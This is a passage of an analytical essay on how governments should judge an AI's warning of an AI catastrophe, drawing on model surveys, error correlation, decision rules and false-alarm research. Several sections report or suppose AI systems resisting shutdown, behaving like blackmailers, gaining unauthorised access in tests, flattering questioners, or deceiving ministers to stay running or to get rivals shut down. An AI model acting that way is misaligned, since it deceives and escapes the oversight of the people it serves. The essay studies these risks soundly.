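Alexander still trusts his own reason in most cases, and reserves learned helplessness for notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. He also admits that this attitude has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

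He could ignore Velikovsky's arguments about ancient history and still hold a well-founded view because archaeologists had spent their careers studying the evidence. He also had no need to get it right quickly. A government facing a new kind of danger may have no settled expert opinion to rely on. If its experts also refused to consider arguments they could not immediately fault, nobody would be left to find out whether the warning was true.

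Knowledge often makes speakers more persuasive, so a government that ignored everyone who could change its mind would ignore many of the best scientists as well as the best lobbyists. And when an event has never happened before, arguments may be most of the evidence available in advance.

It is more reasonable to use a convincing argument first to choose what to investigate, and only later to decide what to believe. A minister whose estimate rises only from 5% to 5.3% has almost no new reason to shut down an industry, but 5% was already reason enough to pay for a few weeks of checking. That checking includes hearing the other side. Costello and colleagues found that after a second conversation corrected the false claims made in the first, people believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers had made sure the correction was true. An equally fluent false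 rebuttal might undo the effect of a sound warning, leaving the ministers where Alexander was after reading Velikovsky's critics.

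## What AI systems say about AI catastrophe, and how much that counts

Ministers who receive a warning from one AI can easily ask other AI systems whether they agree. People may give the answers extra weight when the danger is AI itself, as they would an engineer's doubts about the safety of the engineer's own bridge. But systems that learned from much the same writing may all repeat the same opinion, and their developers may prefer one answer to another. A sufficiently advanced system might even have its own reasons to mislead.

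### 241 models and one question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question's exact wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk queried every model five times at each level of reasoning it offered, without web access, for a total of 3,330 queries costing about $35.

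| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The typical model's figure was thus twice the typical researcher's. The researchers' mean is higher than the models' because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. They named competitive pressure in 10%, accidents and failures within organisations in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. The question's format probably exaggerated this pattern. Each model could choose only one cause, so a model that chose loss of control might also have rated misuse as very dangerous. The question also covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and disempowerment fits runaway AI better than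 it fits a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but going from medium to maximum reasoning raised the top of the range by 2.7 percentage points. Newer models agreed with one another more than older ones did.

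A minister who asked one chatbot once would learn less than these averages suggest, because only about half of the variation among single answers came from consistent differences between models and settings. The rest was chance variation between runs.

The survey question also had no deadline. The ministers' AI gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, which is far more alarming than a 10% chance at any time in the future. A model could, without contradiction, put the long-run risk at 10% and agree with the experts' 0.3% by 2030. So the 241 answers would not confirm the warning even if the ministers took them at face value.

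### Repeating what people have written

Kauk does not take the models' answers at face value, and thinks the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment. Language models learn from human writing, which includes polls of AI researchers and articles about those polls. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on them in other explanations without saying so. Kauk suggests that the answers reflect roughly an average of what people have written, adjusted by the later training that teaches a model how to respond to users.

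Averaging would explain why the models agree so closely when people do not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. About 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, though 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may be off, but the division matches the wide range in the larger survey. If half of all experts thought the risk was 1% and the other half 19%, a model that averaged their views would give 10%, which none of them believes. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

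An average of what people write also gives more weight to those who write more. People who worry about an AI catastrophe presumably write about it more than people who don't, which may be one reason the models' median is higher than the researchers'.

A model's answer that merely repeats expert opinion still has some value, because the experts know the subject. But ministers can read the researchers' survey themselves, and the model also repeats the experts' mistakes, such as their tendency to underestimate AI progress.

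Two of Kauk's findings do not fit the idea that models simply repeat what they have read. First, more expensive models gave higher estimates. If they are better judges, their estimates might reflect something that cheaper models missed, but they may also have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Price is only a rough guide to ability, and although newer models also tend to be more capable, Kauk found no clear tendency for them to give higher estimates. Second, longer reasoning led models to allow for worse outcomes. At least as striking, it did not change their best guess, as one might expect if they were recalling the number rather than working it out.

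### Why so many models count as about one

Most sources are neither perfect copies, like the followers of Goldman's guru, nor fully independent, and statisticians have a formula for cases in between. Suppose that n sources make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error of their average then has a variance of

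σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this is

241 / (1 + 240 × 0.8) = 241 / 193 ≈ 1.25

The whole survey would count as only about 1.25 independent models. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also 1.25 here.

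Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence related to another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for unanimous independent judges.

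Forecasts may be more closely correlated than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models can't raise the count above 1.3. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, 241 people would count as about five independent forecasters.

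The 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share a bias. If two forecasters independently and correctly give an event a 70% chance, and it doesn't happen, both record the same error. Some of the correlation therefore comes from chance rather than bias. Spiro also tested older models, without research tools. But even with Kohli's much lower figure, Kauk's 241 models would count as only about 2.5 independent ones.

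Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%.

Spiro also found that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A bias of that size could account for the entire 10%. The bias is probably smaller for events that a model considers very unlikely. Even close agreement among models that share the bias would not reveal it.

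### What the developers want

Developers choose the text their models are trained on and how the models are trained to answer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed how much the text can matter by training several small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI could behave well or could deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. When they added invented documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, the figure fell to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%.

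The experiment measured the model's choices, not its risk estimates. But a developer who can change a model's behaviour that much with 1% of its training data could probably change those estimates too.

Critics say that developers profit from alarm. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains the commercial logic: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". But Serazio, who studies media, accepts that a warning can be both advertising and true. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat insiders' round numbers without asking for evidence. One of these numbers comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment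 science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years at 10%.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that researchers with no company to promote were giving the same warning years before these companies existed. It adds that executives' motives bear on how far to trust them, not on how dangerous AI is. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the arguments because of who makes them, but it helps less with a 10% estimate given without arguments, because the ministers then have little besides its source to judge it by.

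The same reply points out that executives often play down the danger. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When he testified before Congress in 2023 as head of OpenAI, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but left out that threat.

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 can support either the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger or the suspicion that they play it down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions extinction only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A warning in a prospectus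 is not clearly a boast or an admission against the company's interest, because every company that sells shares to the public has to list its risks, and disclosing a danger makes it harder for investors to complain about it later.

A developer might therefore want its model to sound more worried than the evidence justifies, or less. Kauk's results are some evidence that neither kind of manipulation is the main source of the 10%. The 33 developers are in the United States, China and elsewhere, and they sell different products under different governments. If marketing had determined the estimates, the models would probably disagree more, but those from Chinese developers gave only slightly higher estimates than American ones. Training on much of the same text is a better explanation for such close agreement than 33 developers each deciding to exaggerate by the same amount.

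### What the system might want

A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It is unclear whether any present system has goals stable enough to make it lie about AI risk, but the possibility is serious enough for Anthropic to mention to investors. According to Mills, its prospectus says that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, though it found no sign they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

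A misaligned system that wanted to keep running would have an obvious reason to tell ministers that all was well. Tice and colleagues quote *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which such a system grows more cautious "so as not to vindicate the worriers". Because of this possibility, reassurance is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that the ministers think it 5% likely that the systems they consult are dangerous. A safe system would reassure them 90% of the time, and a dangerous one would do so 80% of the time to avoid suspicion. After hearing reassurance, they should put the danger at

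(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

After hearing a warning, they should put it at

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The warning moves them much further, but only because these invented figures make dangerous systems twice as likely as safe ones to give it.

A misaligned system could also gain from raising an alarm. It might want the government to shut down a rival system, attack another country's data centres, or put the system itself in charge of safety. Even if the danger it described were invented, ministers would be right to worry about AI, because a system that deceives a government is dangerous, but they would be worrying about the wrong system. When they receive a warning, they should consider who is being accused and who would gain power if they acted on it.

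### Testimony against interest

Someone might reply that an AI's warning about AI deserves extra weight because it damages the speaker. People do react this way to one another. The psychologists Petty, Fleming and colleagues give the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. The audience expects a speech in favour of the environment, and if it hears the opposite, it assumes the politician is telling the truth. According to the psychologists, research has consistently found that people trust such speakers more than those who say what their listeners expect.

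American courts rely on a similar idea. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but make an exception for some that could harm the person who made them. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that even people "who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. According to the UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest*, a statement that exposes its speaker to prosecution qualifies only if the speaker understood it was incriminating and other circumstances support it.

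The reasoning requires a speaker who has something to lose, knows it, and would have kept quiet if the statement were false. The models in Kauk's survey do not clearly meet any of these conditions. Each answered an isolated query without consequences for itself. If a model answers 10% because it read that figure, it loses nothing by repeating it.

A chatbot that appears to confess may even be doing what its training rewards. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a video of himself questioning Anthropic's Claude about AI and privacy. Gizmodo recounts that when he asked why companies collect so much personal data, Claude replied, "Money, Senator." Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) says the video implied that "even the AI itself admits" the companies' wrongdoing, and objects that the chatbot has no secrets and simply agrees with whoever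 is asking. Gizmodo also describes a user's test in which Claude admitted to large-scale data collection when the question seemed to come from Sanders, but called it mostly harmless when the question seemed to come from Donald Trump. IBTimes UK reports that Claude reversed its position during the interview after Sanders challenged its first answer.

If a chatbot earns good ratings by agreeing with the questioner, then giving an alarmed senator an alarming answer serves its own interest, so far as it has one. Kauk's neutral prompt avoided this particular problem because it did not reveal who was asking or what they hoped to hear. Ministers who question the AI themselves should also keep this information out of their prompts.

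The argument fits the developer's interest better. Anthropic or OpenAI could presumably have trained its models to give a figure of 1%, and a company that wants light regulation has some reason to do so. The models still give 10%, which is weak evidence that nobody has deliberately lowered the figure. But the company may prefer the higher number, for the reasons its critics give, or may never have checked what its models answer.

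The argument would be stronger for a system that had something to lose by giving the warning. Suppose a system had gone to great lengths in repeated tests to avoid being switched off, and then told its developers to switch it off because it was dangerous. The warning would be hard to explain as a trick, because a false warning would defeat the aim the system had shown in the tests.

Even then, only the damaging part would deserve the extra trust. The *Williamson* judgment, in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, says that an effective way to lie is to mix falsehood with truth, especially truth that sounds persuasive because it is self-incriminating. If an AI admitted that systems like itself are dangerous and added that it alone could protect the country from the others, the admission would not support the second claim.

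Many listeners will not draw these distinctions. If people respond to an AI's apparent confession as they do to the politician's, they will trust its warning about AI more than its warning about a pandemic, although in most cases that extra trust is unearned.

### What models know about themselves

If an AI knew what it could do, it might have better grounds for its estimate than anything it has read. Kauk lists some early signs of this self-knowledge. Models can to some extent predict which questions they will answer correctly, describe habits they acquired in training, and predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can. They can sometimes detect changes to their internal states, though not reliably.

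The evidence on how well models judge their own abilities is less encouraging. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

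In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that each model would fail about half the time. The models could see their earlier results. Some learned to turn down more contracts and made money, but all of them kept predicting they would succeed more than half the time. In longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a larger error. After finishing its tasks, a Gemini model estimated a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%.

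A model that overestimates its own abilities might also overestimate AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, or equally its ability to prevent one, so the direction of the error is uncertain. Programming tasks are also very different from the ministers' problem. Even if a model could predict exactly which bugs it could fix, that would not mean it could predict whether a future system, built by another company, could escape human control.

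### Telling an echo from a judgment

Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Work by Tice and colleagues suggests this is feasible, at least for small models. In one version of their experiment, they discarded about 9% of the training text to remove most discussion of AI, then trained a model on the rest.

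Testing risk estimates would require a more selective filter. A model trained on nothing about AI could hardly estimate its dangers, so researchers would have to remove the polls and predictions from the training data but keep the technical evidence. Some traces would remain, such as articles reporting that scientists fear extinction without giving a number. If the filtered models' estimates varied widely, the original agreement around 10% probably came from repeating the polls and predictions. If the estimates still clustered around 10%, there would be a stronger case that they were based on the technical evidence, though the models would still share any biases in the rest of their training data.

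Researchers could also change the polls instead of removing them. They might train two otherwise identical models on the same evidence about AI, but with text that puts the experts' median at 1% for one model and 40% for the other. The further apart the two models' estimates were, the more the models would be copying the polls. Small models can show whether copying happens, but they may be too weak to make a worthwhile judgment of their own, and running the experiment on a leading model would cost far more.

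The ministers can't wait for that, but they can more simply ask the AI, in separate conversations, for the chance of catastrophe within one year, five years, twenty years and a century. A considered forecast should rise with the period. If the AI gives about 10% each time, it is probably repeating a familiar number regardless of the question. Rising figures would be only weak evidence in its favour, since a system can produce a sensible-looking series without understanding the danger. Kauk also recommends varying the wording, language and context to see how consistent the models' answers are.

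A change in an AI's estimate could be more informative than the estimate itself. Suppose a system had estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe for months, then raised it to 30% after reading a laboratory's unpublished safety tests. Old polls could not explain the increase. The system might still have overreacted or guessed that its questioners wanted alarm, but ministers would know which documents had changed its answer and could ask qualified people to assess them.

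## Why decision makers may not act on a warning they find credible

The ministers may do nothing even if they check the AI's evidence, hear its critics and conclude that 10% is about right. Governments have often failed to act on believable warnings from human experts, and officials warned by an AI would have the same budgets and elections to consider. If an AI is no more credible than a good human adviser, officials will probably ignore its warnings about as often.

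### When a precaution is worth taking

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when to act on a probability. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when

probability of the loss > C / L

The rule dates to at least 1952. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a Google DeepMind weather model, used it to measure the value of a forecast to different users, from those who will act on a small chance of severe weather to those who act only on a confident forecast. The rule is equivalent to Gans's F / (F + M) if F, the harm from a false alarm, is C and M, the extra harm from a missed danger, is L − C.

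A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A government that acts on warnings at exactly that threshold will break even in the long run, but 99 in 100 of its precautions will look wasteful. If it faces 100 separate dangers, each with a 2% chance, taking every precaution costs 100 and prevents losses of about 200, yet about 98 of the precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. A minister who takes ten of them in a career has an 82% chance of never seeing one that was needed.

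Few precautions remove a danger completely. If a restriction would remove only a fraction e of it, the threshold rises to C / (e × L), so a restriction that halves the danger at the same cost is justified only if the probability is at least 2%. The AI's 10% is well above that threshold and the human experts' 0.3% is well below it. An estimate of 2.2%, which ministers might reach after discounting an alarming forecast from an unproven source, is just above it. All three figures may sound small to a busy minister, even though two of them justify the restriction.

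The rule is harder to use when the loss is enormous. If a catastrophe were a million times as bad as the precaution, a one-in-a-million chance would justify acting, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from none. Anyone who could describe a big enough disaster could make a government that followed the rule mechanically take precautions. Ministers therefore have good reason to apply the rule only when there is evidence that the probability is well above zero, as there is with a well-supported estimate of 10%.

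Precautions against catastrophe are also harder to judge afterwards than precautions against bad weather. A road crew that spreads salt can check the temperature the next morning to see whether it was needed. If ministers restrict an industry and no catastrophe follows, they cannot tell whether they prevented one or whether it was never coming, so even the rare justified precaution may look like a waste.

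Ministers may also have a higher threshold for acting than the public they serve. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* points out that the people who issue a warning and the people who receive it have different things at stake. The same is true of ministers and voters. By Gans's formula, a minister who thinks being blamed for a needless shutdown would be half as bad as being blamed for a catastrophe has a personal threshold of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. That minister could fully believe the AI's estimate of 10% and still decline to act, even if the public would be better off acting at 1%.

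The eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985 killed more than 20,000 people, although scientists had already published a map of the places in danger. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

People may be more forgiving of false alarms than officials fear. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the lasting criticism that followed Nevado del Ruiz and the deadly eruptions in Japan in 2014 and New Zealand in 2019 with the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, which later reviewers judged justified even though the feared eruption never came. But a few eruptions can't show how voters would judge a government that had halted a major industry, and reviewers may not vindicate an evacuation until long after the next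 election.

### How much damage false alarms do

A government that acts on a warning and sees nothing happen may find it harder to get people to act next time. In experiments published in 1984 as *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers, cancelled the threat and then threatened them again. He found that a cancelled threat made the next one less frightening. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie (2023) draws on his work to add that people who prepared for a threat that never came can feel they have lost face. In the town of Carnation, according to Nautilus, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it had sounded that day, she would have felt a rush of panic but waited to find out whether it was real.

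Well-designed alarms are especially prone to this problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, so operators trust them less and respond more slowly. The cost and loss rule also recommends a low threshold when the danger is great, so following it will produce many false alarms.

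*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured the effect directly. Students managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Some students got advice on when to salt from a computer program that used this threshold, and others from one that was more or less cautious. The last column of the table compares these students with others who had no program.

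| Program advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Increase in decisions that matched the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 16% |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 17% |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 0% |

The best possible advice was a false alarm almost two-thirds of the time. More false alarms reduced the program's influence, slightly fewer made no significant difference, and the program that missed most of the freezing nights had no influence. In Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the researchers say false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, and they describe the effect as moderate. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms.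 With the 20% program, it raised the increase in the last column from 11% to 20%.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate raises expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

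That would be a large effect, but studies of how people respond to actual warnings find a smaller effect or none. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but the correlation was only about −0.2, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variation in who sheltered. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. They concluded that worries about a complacent public may be exaggerated.

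Most people apparently don't notice false alarms, so it is hard to see how false alarms could discourage them from acting on warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of their areas were false. Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in income, past storms or attitudes to risk, which could explain any difference in how people there respond to warnings.

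Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel avoided this problem in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023) by randomly assigning people to forecasts of different quality. Their British participants decided over ten imaginary seasons how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. On average, about 28% of warnings from an accurate forecasting system were false alarms, compared with about 57% from a system prone to them. People who had used the system prone to false alarms later paid less for protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast. People whose system had often missed extreme seasons later paid more for protection, whether or not they received a warning.

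These studies suggest that a few false alarms would not ruin an AI forecaster's credibility, at least with the public. But the National Weather Service does not announce its false alarms, whereas everyone would hear if a government restricted an industry because of an AI's warning. The experiments also tested false-alarm rates only up to about 70%, not 99%. Explaining a false alarm may limit the damage. According to Mackie, people who understand why one happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning. She compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Some people will blame the forecaster, though. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few thought forecasters had lied.

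A government can allow for lost trust by adding it to the cost of acting. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) does something similar in a mathematical model of flood warnings, where each false alarm leaves people less prepared for later floods. In the model, forecasters should avoid some false alarms even if precautions are free. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the lost trust does 2 units of harm, and the catastrophe would do 100. Counting lost trust raises the probability at which acting is worthwhile from 1% to 3%. This is a reason to withhold a warning of a 2% risk, but not a warning of a 10% risk.

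An alarm that seems false may only be early. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor to model when an intelligence analyst should raise an alert. The model assumes that a crisis will certainly happen eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. An analyst who assumed the same about AI would never have to count a warning as false, and ministers should not accept the assumption without evidence. Even if it were true, premature alarms could still teach people to ignore the subject, a pattern known as the Lemoine effect.

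### What happened to warnings that reached governments

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined the Japanese attack on Hawaii in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had decoded Japanese diplomatic messages and expected war. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning. But the navy's message listed possible targets in South East Asia and did not mention Hawaii. The army commander there believed the warning and acted on it, but he prepared for sabotage rather than an air attack. He had his aircraft parked close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

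The message might have worked if it had said what to expect and what to do. An AI's warning of a 10% chance of "a catastrophe" has the same weakness, because precautions against an engineered virus differ greatly from those against a system that escapes its developers' control.

Wohlstetter is better known for explaining why nobody put the evidence together in time. The signs of an attack on Hawaii were mixed in with many more that pointed elsewhere, and only the attack showed which ones had mattered. Her book is therefore also a warning against blaming officials for missing what seems obvious later.

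In a 1978 essay on why intelligence failures are inevitable, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that leaders cause the worst failures more often than analysts do, partly because they interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. On this account, leaders most readily heed warnings that match their expectations, which a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe rarely will. Betts doubted that reform could solve the problem, because a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive to its warnings.

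In May 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October, its leaders hesitated over similar signs and approved full mobilisation only on the morning that Egypt and Syria attacked. Mobilising is expensive, and the false alarm in May had strengthened the position of the advisers who thought war unlikely.

Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto think that such accounts too readily blame leaders for not listening. Their *Warning about War* (2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of the person making it as well as the person hearing it. In their account, much depends on whether officials already know and trust the person warning them. Officials are also more willing to listen when a warning comes with something feasible to do. This favours an AI that a ministry has consulted for years over one giving it a first forecast. The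 point about feasible action also fits Leicht's complaint that hardly anyone turns predictions about AI into political strategy.

*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines experts who foresaw disasters but were ignored. Its cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. The experts had proven technical knowledge and argued from data, but some of them were abrasive or visibly anxious. Officials found it easiest to dismiss a warning when nothing like the disaster had happened before, when it sounded outlandish, or when several agencies could each regard it as someone else's job. An AI can always be polite, which removes the obstacle of an abrasive manner, but it can do little about the others. Clarke and Eddy also considered warnings whose outcome was still unknown, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's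 about AI.

Clarke and Eddy's method makes neglected experts look more reliable than they are, because they started with disasters and then looked for people who had predicted them. Suppose 100 equally qualified experts gave equally alarming warnings, all were ignored, and seven came true. In a book about those seven disasters, every ignored expert would have been right, even though 93% of the warnings were wrong. Seven percent is still far above a 1% threshold, so Clarke and Eddy may be right that governments should investigate these warnings. But nobody can calculate the real proportion without also counting the experts who were wrong.

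Historians also have trouble counting the warnings that worked, because when a government heeds one and prevents a disaster, there may be nothing to investigate. For example, governments and companies spent heavily to fix computers before the year 2000, very little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. We can therefore learn from famous failures how governments come to ignore good warnings, but not how often they do.

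### Giving officials a number

A numerical forecast is less vague than the 1941 messages, but experts have reasons not to give one. At the Harvard Kennedy School session in June 2026, Tetlock said that high-status forecasters gain little from explicit numbers. "The best they can do is tie", he said, and more often they risk losing status by being wrong. He added that people have very limited ability to predict events but great confidence in how they explain them afterwards. An AI has no such status to protect, although its developer might.

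Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the same session that researchers should begin with questions policymakers care about instead of ones from the academic literature. One such question for the ministers is how much a restriction would help.

Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that emergency managers spend most of their time on events that are both likely and serious, which leaves less for unlikely disasters. She judges success by the harm avoided, so she would count a disaster response as a success if 4,000 people died but 100,000 would have died otherwise. A government that used this standard would have less reason to see a precaution as wasted. But it would need a believable estimate of what would have happened without the precaution, and AI forecasters have been weak at such estimates. Kayyem wanted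 predictions to take her "up to the point of decision", with people responsible for the decision itself.

Officials might still prefer a plain recommendation to a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared the two in an experiment with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. For half of the students, paying cost 75 tokens, so they should have paid only when the probability of a loss reached 75%. The probability averaged 50%, so their best choice was usually to take the chance.

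Probabilities were better than recommendations at persuading people to depart from their usual choice. A recommendation sounds certain, so people lost more faith in recommendations when one turned out to be unnecessary. Recommendations worked better when the usual choice was the right one, and giving people both captured most of the benefits of each. A further experiment produced little evidence that explaining how the program had reached its recommendation could replace the probability.

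The ministers face a much lower probability, and low probabilities may be harder to act on. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, salting was the better choice once the chance of freezing exceeded about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw that figure salted less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature. Even when the program also advised them to salt, students who saw the probability left the roads unsalted more than half the time in this range. They seem to have decided against salting because a 20% chance of ice meant there would probably be no ice, even though the risk was high enough to justify salting. Ministers could make the same mistake with a 10% chance of catastrophe, even if they believed the number.

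The ministers need to know the absolute size of the risk to compare the danger with the cost of a precaution. If an adviser says only that the danger is more than 30 times what the experts estimate, instead of giving the figures of 10% and 0.3%, the ministers don't get that information. The ratio makes the danger sound bigger, which might get their attention, but it doesn't tell them how large the risk is.

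### Two reactions to forecasts about AI

Scott Alexander, whose movement backs a US–Chinese treaty to slow down AI, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he doubted AI forecasters when they gave the treaty a chance of only 1% or 2.2%. By the cost and loss rule, he could have accepted the forecast and kept backing the treaty. If a treaty would prevent a loss of 100, a campaign that raised its chance of success from zero to 1% would be worth any cost below 1. If the chance would be almost 1% without the campaign, the same effort might be a waste. Neither forecast distinguishes between these cases, because Alexander asked how likely the treaty was, not how much his movement could change the odds.

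Because he doubted the forecasters, he didn't have to do this calculation. Ministers who did the same would never have to explain why a 10% risk was acceptable. Asking for both the probability and the threshold for acting would at least show whether the disagreement is about the danger or about how much to give up to avoid it.

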